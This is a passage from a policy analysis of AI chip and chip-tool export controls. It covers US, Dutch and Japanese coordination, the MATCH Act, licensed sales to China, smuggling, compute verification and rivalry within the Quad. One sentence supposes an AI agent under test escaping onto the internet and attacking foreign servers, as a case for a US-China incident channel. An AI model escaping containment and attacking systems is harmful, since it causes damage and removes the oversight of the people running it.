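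Washington has the legal power to control AI chips alone and needs allies mainly to catch smugglers. Chip-making machines are harder to control, because ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands and the Japanese toolmakers build mostly in Japan. The United States could claim jurisdiction over many of those machines too, since ASML gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, but it has mostly preferred to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to write their own rules. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. The exemption gave the Dutch and Japanese governments a reason to keep their controls close to the American ones.

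### The understanding of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States barred its toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced chip factories. To keep Chinese buyers from turning to ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, it persuaded Dutch and Japanese officials on 27 January 2023 to introduce controls as well. Both governments put them into law later that year.

| Government | In force | What the first rules covered | Main later additions |
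|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022 | AI chips; tools and staff for China's advanced chip factories | October 2023: more chips and two older ASML models; December 2024: high-speed memory and more tools |
| Japan | 23 July 2023 | 23 types of equipment, including lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning | Further items from 2024 |
| Netherlands | 1 September 2023 | The better immersion lithography machines and some deposition tools | September 2024: the two older ASML models; April 2025: some measuring and inspection tools |

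Immersion machines belong to the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) generation of lithography. ASML has never shipped China the newer extreme-ultraviolet machines, because the Dutch government has not licensed their export. A factory can still make quite advanced chips with DUV machines by printing the same layer in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips.

This was a strong result for a small coalition. The obligations are precise because each country's law describes the equipment by technical specification, as COCOM's lists did. Customs officers can check compliance, and a company that ignores the rules breaks its own country's law. The three countries also make most of the world's advanced chip-making machines. No other minilateral arrangement on chips or AI comes close on all of these points.

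The main weakness of this coordination was that it was slow. The Dutch rules took effect almost eleven months after the American ones, and ASML held licences to ship some restricted machines to China until the end of 2023. By then SMIC had used DUV machines it already owned to make the processor in a new Huawei phone, released in August 2023, with a 7-nanometre process that the American rules were meant to keep it from using.

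### Servicing, older machines and components

American, Japanese and Dutch rules have never matched completely. In October 2022 the United States restricted people as well as goods, so American toolmakers had to pull engineers out of advanced Chinese factories within days. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands has a comparable general ban on helping such factories, and their companies have kept servicing machines they had sold, with licences where their governments required them. These machines need spare parts, software updates and constant adjustment, so a supplier that stopped servicing them could reduce the output of equipment it delivered years ago, which no restriction on new sales can do.

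The next gap in the controls was older machines. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two ASML models that Dutch rules did not cover, if the buyer was a Chinese factory making advanced chips. The Dutch government took over licensing of both models eleven months later. Simpler DUV machines remained on sale. The Dutch and Japanese rules do not single out China, so their officials judge applications case by case, while American officials usually presume refusal.

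A third difference is in controls on components. Chinese toolmakers buy lenses, pumps, valves and other parts abroad, and controls on finished equipment will achieve less as the toolmakers' machines improve. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, a U.S. House bill now before Congress, would therefore restrict components as well as the machines. Washington tightened its controls on parts for Chinese toolmakers in December 2024, and its partners have not fully followed.

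### What Chinese factories bought

Chinese purchases rose after the three governments acted. China accounted for 14% of ASML's sales in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Across all suppliers, Chinese spending on chip-making equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI.

Several factors contributed to these figures, so they do not by themselves show that the controls failed. Chinese firms stockpiled machines before the rules took effect and bought heavily for older kinds of chip, which the three governments had chosen not to restrict. Some of ASML's Chinese deliveries in 2023 also filled orders from earlier years, which the company could meet because demand elsewhere was weak. The figures show that announcing controls months before enforcing them weakens them, and that a rule based on one generation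 of machine moves spending to the generation below. China's share of ASML's net revenue has since fallen, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts it at about one-fifth.

Partners can see where chip-making machines are sold because ASML publishes its sales by country and customs agencies record shipments by product. Much less evidence exists on what a factory does with a machine after installing it, and controls that separate advanced from ordinary chips depend on that use.

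### A bill to make allies match

Congress is considering a bill that would set a deadline for coordinating these controls instead of relying on persuasion. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that members introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 and that the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Senators introduced their version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April.

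The bill would ban sales of DUV lithography machines to anyone in China and name five Chinese chip firms in the statute as restricted buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that if they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment, and that the requirement covers servicing as well as sales. In effect, the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands received in December 2024 would depend on matching American controls in detail.

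American producers also have a commercial interest in coordinated controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists an uneven playing field for them and Chinese access to tools from ASML, Nikon and Canon among the problems the bill's sponsors want to fix. Congress gave the same two reasons for coordinating controls when COCOM existed.

The Dutch government has fought the US bill for months. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and Dutch and European officials argue that it violates sovereignty and would speed up China's work on rival technology (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026). Jetten also maintains that existing agreements are enough (Dagblad010, *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, 2026). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that allies should agree on export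 controls and not impose them on one another (Xinhua, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the bill passed, he would tell the American administration "to not enforce it" (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026).

Sjoerdsma's fallback is weaker than it sounds because the bill is meant to remove the discretion he would be appealing to. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* contrasts a nearly permanent statute with the present controls, which an administration can change at will. A statute would assure a Dutch minister who gives up ASML's sales that a later president could not simply resume the American ones. But allies would be complying with an American law, and a government that complies under threat has little reason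 to look for breaches the Americans have missed.

In early December it was unclear whether the bill would pass. Legislators had added it to the annual defence bill in July, along with two other measures on chips and China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the Senate Banking chairman, Tim Scott, backed a set of chip measures for the final package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Dagblad010 expected a vote in mid-December and thought the proposal was almost certain to pass as long as it stayed in the defence bill. But on 8 December IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the text was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

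### From rationing chips to selling them

The United States changed its own chip export policy several times while pressing its allies to maintain controls on chip-making machines. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen partners, including Australia, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could buy advanced AI chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Other countries, including India, each had a national allowance of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies.

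The rule divided the Quad, since Australia and Japan were in the top tier and India was not. It would also have divided the later Pax Silica group. Of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain had unlimited access alongside the United States, while India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates faced caps. The rule offered middle-tier governments a bargain that a coalition could have used: they could double their allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. No government had time to test the offer, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

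Policy on sales to China was even less steady. In April 2025 the administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall within the earlier limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the far more powerful H200. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to export (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Tencent had permission for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. The four buyers that the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026).

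The US government approved the sale of almost 580,000 Nvidia chips to China in exchange for a cut of the revenue, according to the *Washington Post*, as quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). If an H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 40% of that capacity for useful work, about 32,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's safety law, in 90 days. If all 580,000 chips were H200s, they could complete 18 such runs in the same time.

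Far fewer chips have reached China than the U.S. has approved. The approval records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and label the entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping and left China out of its forecast. At about $27,000 a chip, that quarter's sales would be about 90,000 chips, enough for nearly three of the 90-day runs.

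There is some logic to selling China chips while denying it the machines that make them. A chip wears out or falls behind within a few years, and its seller can stop supplying more, whereas a lithography machine can turn out chips for decades. Nvidia's sales to Chinese developers also take customers from Huawei. But the United States is asking the Dutch to forgo a fifth of ASML's revenue on the ground that China must not have advanced chips. It weakens that case by licensing American companies to sell China such chips and taking a share of the revenue. The policy also shows partners that an American limit can be lifted within months, which gives them a reason to wait before matching the next one.

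The US government has meanwhile moved from capping friendly countries' chip purchases to promoting them. Under a July 2025 executive order, it backs groups of American companies that offer foreign buyers packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. On 18 November 2026 the White House announced that the programme, now called the SI Exports Program, would supply government-controlled clouds to the Philippines and Malaysia. *'Whoever wins SI wins'* (Stan, 2026) notes that several of the technology deals announced that day were intentions or offers, including one for a data centre in Brunei worth nearly $1 billion. The January 2025 rule would have capped purchases by all three countries.

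### How much compute China has

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). China has plenty of electricity but is held back by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

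Even if Horinger grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of new AI computing capacity worldwide, it would need almost three years to close the 14-fold gap and reach Colossus 2's present size. This compares single sites, and a developer can spread work over several, but the United States also has a large lead in the national totals.

The controls explain part of the American lead over China in AI computing power, though nobody can say how much. American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and TSMC was ahead of SMIC before any of these rules existed. The controls on chip-making machines probably contributed most, because without them Chinese factories could have bought extreme-ultraviolet machines and made better chips for Huawei in larger numbers.

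China's gap in AI models is much smaller than its gap in hardware. Its developers can learn from published research and other companies' models, and they can concentrate their compute on a few training runs. Scarce compute still limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run at once. A coalition that uses chip controls to slow the spread of a dangerous capability should therefore expect a delay of months, even when the hardware gap is years long.

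### Smuggling and rented access

Smugglers and cloud companies both weaken efforts to deny China AI chips. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is about right, the licences that Washington issued for Nvidia chips between December 2025 and May 2026 would, if fully used, supply four times as many chips as smugglers did in 2024. The range is wide because nobody has to report where a chip is after its first sale.

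A suspected breach of export controls can go unresolved for years, as with Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Commerce Department investigators began examining in 2024 whether it was routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which found no public charges as of 1 December 2026. According to Gioino, in May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and Nvidia blocked further sales the next month. Nvidia has said it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed.

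Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied that chips were being diverted, but on 1 December he acknowledged under oath, in an interview with House lawmakers, that some had reached China. Two days later he told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to anyone who diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Sources told ABC News that the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in a smuggling investigation (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026).

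In the Toshiba affair, too, a government relied for months on the seller's account. But COCOM met regularly, so the Americans could confront Japan there with their evidence. The United States and Singapore both belong to Pax Silica, whose members promise to guard against illicit technology transfers, but there is no sign that they used it to handle the case.

Renting is harder to stop because much of it is legal. Export licences cover the movement of goods, and a chip in Malaysia does not move when an engineer in Beijing logs in to it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives of data to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export-control law, and Mollman lists remote computing among lawmakers' current concerns.

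Allies would matter more in controlling cloud rental of chips than in controlling direct sales. An American rule can apply to a data centre in Johor because it contains Nvidia chips, but the cloud company's customer records are in Malaysia, and any inspectors would have to be Malaysian or invited. A joint rule would require each host country to make its cloud companies identify who is renting large numbers of chips and on whose behalf. None of the small coalitions has agreed on such a rule.

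### Conditions in place of denial

Knowing who uses which chips would also help governments attach safety conditions to compute. A supplier government could allow a sale only if the buyer agreed to report large training runs, prove where the chips were, or stop training at an agreed limit. Such conditions appeal to people who worry about accidents and misuse as well as about China, because they would bind careless developers in friendly countries too.

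No coalition has tried it. The closest attempts came from the United States alone, and none survived:

- Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their largest training runs and owners to report very large computing clusters, until Trump revoked it.
- A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report when they trained large models that could aid cyberattacks. The department never finished it.
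- The tier rule required security standards at approved data centres abroad and placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

The conditions in force today concern diversion and money. Under the licensing policy of January 2026, chips for China must pass through independent testing in the United States, and buyers must screen their customers. Those terms would help find smugglers but do not limit what a buyer may train. The SI Exports Program would be a natural place for safety terms, since foreign governments want what it offers. The executive order behind it requires each package to include security measures for the models but does not require testing them for dangerous capabilities. Pax Silica's proposed working group on supply-chain security hubs could also take up the subject, if Washington wanted it to.

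### What verification would need

To verify a promise about compute, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Location is easier to establish, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in the defence package, addresses it. The Act would require a mechanism to track advanced chips sold abroad, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's own staff had told him tracking was feasible.

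The signalling method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. That rules out mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. Real networks are slower than light, but the delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The test fails if someone extracts the key and answers from a computer in Singapore, so the key must be very hard to remove from the hardware.

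Inspections would catch some cheating that signals miss, and they work for older chips that cannot sign anything. The House committee's version calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that a company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move borrowed chips into the building. Rehman compares this unfavourably with nuclear inspections, which use surprise. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and could choose a weaker method than signals. Nvidia may move sooner on its own. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that the company will make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

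Enforcing limits on training requires knowing what chips are doing as well as where they are. An inspector would have to distinguish training from answering users, which the same chips can do. Training usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, so power use and network traffic offer clues, and cloud companies already record both for billing. But a developer could split a run among data centres in several countries, keeping each part below the reporting threshold, and only someone with all the records could add them up. Under more ambitious proposals, chips would keep signed records of their work, which inspectors could compare with what the developer declared. Nobody has operated such a system at the scale of a frontier laboratory.

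The members would also have to share their inspection findings. A 90-day training run at California's threshold takes about 32,000 chips. If Japan's inspectors found 20,000 chips training a model and Australia's found 15,000 training the same model, neither count would reach that number, but the total would exceed it. Sharing the records would reveal companies' business information, so partners would need rules on who could read them, much as they do for evaluation results.

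The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers a model, because its members make inspection a condition of sale. A similar rule for compute could require any buyer of more than, say, 10,000 advanced chips to admit foreign inspectors. India or the Gulf states might accept that in return for a reliable supply. But export conditions apply only to importers, and most frontier training takes place in the United States on chips that never leave the country. To limit the largest training runs, a coalition would need American laboratories to accept the same inspections and Washington to let foreign officials read the results. The system would still not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells within China.

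## How strategic competition has limited the coalitions

"Strategic competition", often blamed for the coalitions' thin results, covers three relationships with different effects. Competition with China gives the members a reason to cooperate, but they also compete with one another over tariffs and customers, which discourages cooperation. The United States also bargains with Beijing separately, so its partners cannot be sure how long an American position will last.

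### Rivalry with China

China has used its control of mineral supplies to put pressure on other countries several times, and the coalitions have tended to adjust their agenda in response. In April 2025 Beijing answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and on 1 July the Quad's foreign ministers launched a critical minerals initiative. In November, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. In January 2026 Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to any buyer that might add to Japan's military strength. The Quad announced its minerals framework in May, and in Atlanta in October the United States promised $10 million for recycling plants in India and Southeast Asia, as 观察者网 reported.

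Minerals, chips and cables suit an agenda of strategic competition because a rival can cut them off, and every member gains from a second source. A frontier safety commitment would mostly restrain the members' own firms, or at least America's. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tied safety to competition, arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

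This argument has some merit, since defenders with better models can find flaws before attackers do. But a lead doesn't stop criminals from misusing an American model, and it shrinks if someone steals the weights. In a memo before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Protecting weights is therefore the one safety measure that rivalry with China makes a higher priority, which probably explains why the San Francisco Declaration seems to cover it and doesn't mention testing.

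In its 2026 statements, the Quad objected to coercion without naming China. In Atlanta, a Reuters reporter asked US Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether the ministers meant China. Rubio replied that the Quad objects to behaviour, not to any country, but added that everyone could see the behaviour came repeatedly from one country.

The Quad left China unnamed partly because Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping 19 days later. But its leaders also did so under Biden, so older reasons probably matter more. India has a disputed border with China, where a clash killed 20 Indian soldiers in 2020, and has worked since late 2024 to ease tensions there. Australia sells more to China than to any other country. The Southeast Asian governments that the Quad wants to help mostly refuse to take sides.

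Omitting China's name from a coalition text matters little when the project is a cable. It need not weaken export controls either, since the Dutch and Japanese rules on chip-making machines work without naming China. The omission would matter more in a commitment about who may rent chips or receive model weights, because officials would have to agree on which customers to refuse.

Chinese officials and state media criticized the coalitions despite this tact. People's Daily's *'The Quad is not an anti-China coalition'* (2026), a reprinted Global Times editorial, argued that the group's actions make it a tool of containment, whatever American officials call it. The day after the San Francisco Declaration, spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular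 Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* argued that shutting China out will raise costs and cause the members' own companies to lose markets.

The charge is partly right. A group without China cannot bind Chinese developers, and ASML's sales figures show what the Netherlands stands to lose. But Beijing doesn't object to small groups as such, since on 19 November it hosted a summit of only China, Russia and the United States. When a Turkish reporter asked whether a regular "G3" might weaken existing institutions, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesperson replied that China regards all countries as equal (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026). No government seems to have left a coalition because of this criticism, and China's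 market and minerals have had more effect.

### Why the Quad went 26 months without a summit

The clearest damage from rivalry among members is the Quad's missed 2025 leaders' summit, which India was due to host. On 7 August the United States put a 25% tariff on Indian goods, and on 27 August it added another 25% to penalize India for buying Russian oil. Four days later Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was in Tianjin, on his first visit to China in seven years, to meet Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin.

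In October 2025 Trump, Takaichi and Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese all went to regional meetings in Kuala Lumpur, while Modi joined only by video, citing Diwali. The four leaders could easily have met on the sidelines if Washington and New Delhi had been on good terms.

The tariff dispute doesn't explain the whole gap. On 2 February 2026 Trump announced a deal that cut the tariff to 18%, but the leaders didn't meet for more than nine months afterward. Changes of government had caused earlier delays, when Trump took office in January 2025 and Japan changed prime ministers that October. After the deal, the war in Iran and Trump's trip to Beijing in May took up some of the president's time. The summit eventually took place on the sidelines of another regional meeting, two days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

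The Quad does not seem to have been a priority for Trump, who met Xi three times in 2026 and the other Quad leaders together once. Some observers suspect that he was avoiding the group so as not to annoy Beijing, but the Manila date counts against that, because a president who feared Xi's reaction is unlikely to have chosen that week.

The summit mattered to the Quad's reputation. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Business Standard that without a meeting in 2026, many analysts would have concluded that the group was "dying a second death" (*Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts*, 2026).

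The dispute may also have delayed India's entry into Pax Silica. India was not among the founders in December 2025, when the 50% tariff was in force, and it signed 18 days after the tariff deal. But the American ambassador had already announced in January that India would be invited, so the deal probably eased the signing more than it caused it.

### India's many partners

India's policy of keeping ties with all sides limits the Quad in a way that a trade deal cannot fix. India buys oil and weapons from Russia, avoids formal alliances, and in 2026 chairs BRICS, which includes China and Russia. A common list of forbidden buyers would force India to choose sides, which is one reason to doubt that the Quad will ever agree on export controls.

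The same policy lets India sign many modest agreements at once. Over about five months in 2026, it joined Pax Silica and reached AI agreements with Japan and with Australia and Canada. A stricter ally of Washington might have kept to the American wording on safety. India's flexibility therefore makes binding controls harder and voluntary safety work somewhat easier.

India also has reason to wonder whether the State Department represents the whole US government. In June 2026 the Pentagon dropped "Indo" from the name of its Indo-Pacific Command, while the State Department called the Quad a priority. Ken Moriyasu of the Hudson Institute advised India not to "overread any Quad statement", because it reflects the State Department's position and not the Pentagon's.

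### Competition for customers

American companies want to sell to the same governments that Washington asks for help. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology firms. A company that disliked a Japanese or Indian law requiring American developers to test their models could call it unfair in much the same way, even though it would not be a digital tax. The threat gives partners a reason to keep AI rules voluntary.

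The Quad's projects also raise, on a smaller scale, the question of which members' firms get the business. Japan's NEC and Fujitsu sell Open RAN equipment, yet Palau chose three American suppliers. The AI accelerator could have the same result, since "trusted" AI for Southeast Asia will mostly mean American models on American chips. Japan and India may accept that for now, but they are funding domestic AI and will want a share for their own firms.

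Commercial rivalry has delayed agreements more often than it has ended them. It delayed the Dutch controls on chip-making machines in 2023, and it drives much of the opposition to the bill that would make allies match American rules. No government has withdrawn from cooperation altogether in either case.

### What Washington agreed with Beijing

The American truce with China began in the autumn of 2025, and American partners bore some of the harm. On 29 September, Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. The rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the list. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, citing concerns about the firm's management and denying that it acted under American pressure. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers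 in Europe and Japan ran short of simple chips.

Trump and Xi then made a deal. China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States suspended its rule on affiliates until 10 November 2026, Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported. The Dutch suspended their order on Nexperia on 19 November. The Netherlands, a US partner, had gone through a damaging dispute with China, while the related American rule lasted six weeks. China's rare-earth promise to Washington did not protect Japan, which faced new Chinese restrictions in January.

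Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meetings set up a Board of Trade, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and better communication on AI risks, and extended the truce to 10 January 2027. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

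The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. The United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence".

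In November, Bessent said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If an agent under test at a California laboratory got onto the internet and started attacking servers in Shanghai, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American addresses. A quick message that it was an accident, with technical details to help block it, might prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other, and a government that feared embarrassment could decide that an accident was not serious enough to report.

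At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi discussed military AI. Bessent described the result in one version as requiring human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and in another as barring AI from acting alone in "major" military actions. A small drone strike chosen by software would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Outsiders could not easily check compliance, since they cannot see whether an officer made the decision to strike or merely clicked a button.

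Both ideas have precedents. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 military promise covers more weapons but is worded more vaguely. The incident channel is the larger advance because it could lead to a specific duty.

The coalitions have nothing like that channel. The Quad's members can pass warnings between their cyber agencies, but no coalition has announced a procedure for AI incidents, even though coalition members trust one another far more than Washington and Beijing do. Washington and Beijing, however, have more to warn each other about, because their companies build nearly all the leading models, and they lack the informal contacts that allies can fall back on.

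American officials have limited how far AI talks with China can go. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China is more supportive and calls the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing objects to rules that others write without it, which would help explain its support for talks between equals.

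### Two weeks in November

The bargaining and the coalition-building came to a head almost together.

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–14 | South Korea's foreign minister visits China |
| 15 | Ten governments, including South Korea, sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| 16 | Washington tightens controls on advanced chips for China, including chips rented abroad |
| 17 | The Quad's leaders meet in Manila |
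| 19 | Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen, and the two also meet Putin |
| 23–25 | The Dutch foreign minister visits China |

Washington postponed none of the events just before Shenzhen, though it would probably have postponed at least one if its bargaining with China had been crowding out the coalitions. Trump and Xi still reached an agreement on military AI, which Bessent insisted had nothing to do with competition. So far the bargaining has changed some American measures, mainly the affiliates rule and the sale of H200 chips, but it has not cancelled any coalition's work.

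Partner governments have said little in public about the talks. They have some reason to welcome the diplomacy, since a crisis between Washington and Beijing would hurt them too. Japan has more cause to worry. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump, after a call with Xi, had advised Takaichi not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan. Tokyo denied that he had told her to soften her tone. The Korean and Dutch visits to China may have had nothing to do with Trump's diplomacy, but they show that other members are also maintaining their own contacts with Beijing.

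### Does competition explain the thin results?

Rivalry with China has been intense since at least 2022, so it cannot by itself explain why some projects worked and others didn't. Rivalry among coalition members varied more.

| Case | Rivalry among the members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip-making machines, 2023 | High: Dutch and Japanese toolmakers stood to lose sales | In force in all three countries |
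| Missile data for the US, Japan and South Korea, 2023 | High until that year: Japan had restricted chip materials for Korea since 2019 | Running by the deadline |
| AUKUS licence exemption, 2024 | Low | In force |
| Quad farm research on AI, from 2023 | Low | Six small projects |
| US-Japan-South Korea talks on AI safety, 2024 | Moderate | Faded after the change of government in Washington |
| Quad working groups, late 2025 | High: 50% tariff on India | Kept meeting every month |
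| Quad summit, 2025 | High | Did not take place |

Rivalry among members does not explain the coalitions' record well. Two of the best results came from countries with serious commercial disputes, and the farm research stayed small although nobody was fighting over it. Its budget is a better explanation. The missed summit fits the rivalry explanation best, but the same tariffs did not stop officials from meeting. The United States Studies Centre suggests that working groups may be insulated from high-level politics despite the Quad's thin structure. That seems right for disaster relief, which each country's agencies can pay for themselves. Such insulation would not be enough for a safety commitment, which needs ministers to impose costs on companies.

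Each project that succeeded had a narrow, checkable task and at least one government that badly wanted it done. The lack of a secretariat explains little about why other projects failed, since the chip-tool countries delivered without one and the US-Japan-South Korea group dropped AI safety despite having one.

Changes of government explain the loss of the safety wording better than any form of rivalry. The Biden administration competed hard with China on chips while pursuing joint testing and safety talks with allies. The rivalry continued after January 2025, but the safety wording mostly disappeared. The Pentagon's review of AUKUS also reflected a new administration's priorities more than a quarrel among the three member countries.

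Supporters of the competition thesis can answer that the new administration dropped safety because of China. Trump has described beating China as what matters most in AI, and officials who believe that will see testing rules as a handicap. The objection is fair, and the effects of rivalry with China are hard to separate from those of the change in administration. Still, the same administration has held back US companies' best hacking models and has agreed with China to limit military AI. Leaders can compete with China and still adopt safety measures when they think the danger reaches their own country. Rivalry mostly affects which measures they will consider, making them more willing to keep technology from China than to slow development at home.

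The seven cases are not enough to settle the question. The United States took part in all of them, so a pattern specific to American policy could be mistaken for a general rule about small groups.

### Competition as the glue

There is a good argument that these groups would hardly exist without competition. The first Quad ended in 2008, when Australia withdrew and all four governments wanted better relations with Beijing. It resumed in 2017, after those relations had worsened. COCOM also disbanded soon after the Soviet Union collapsed.

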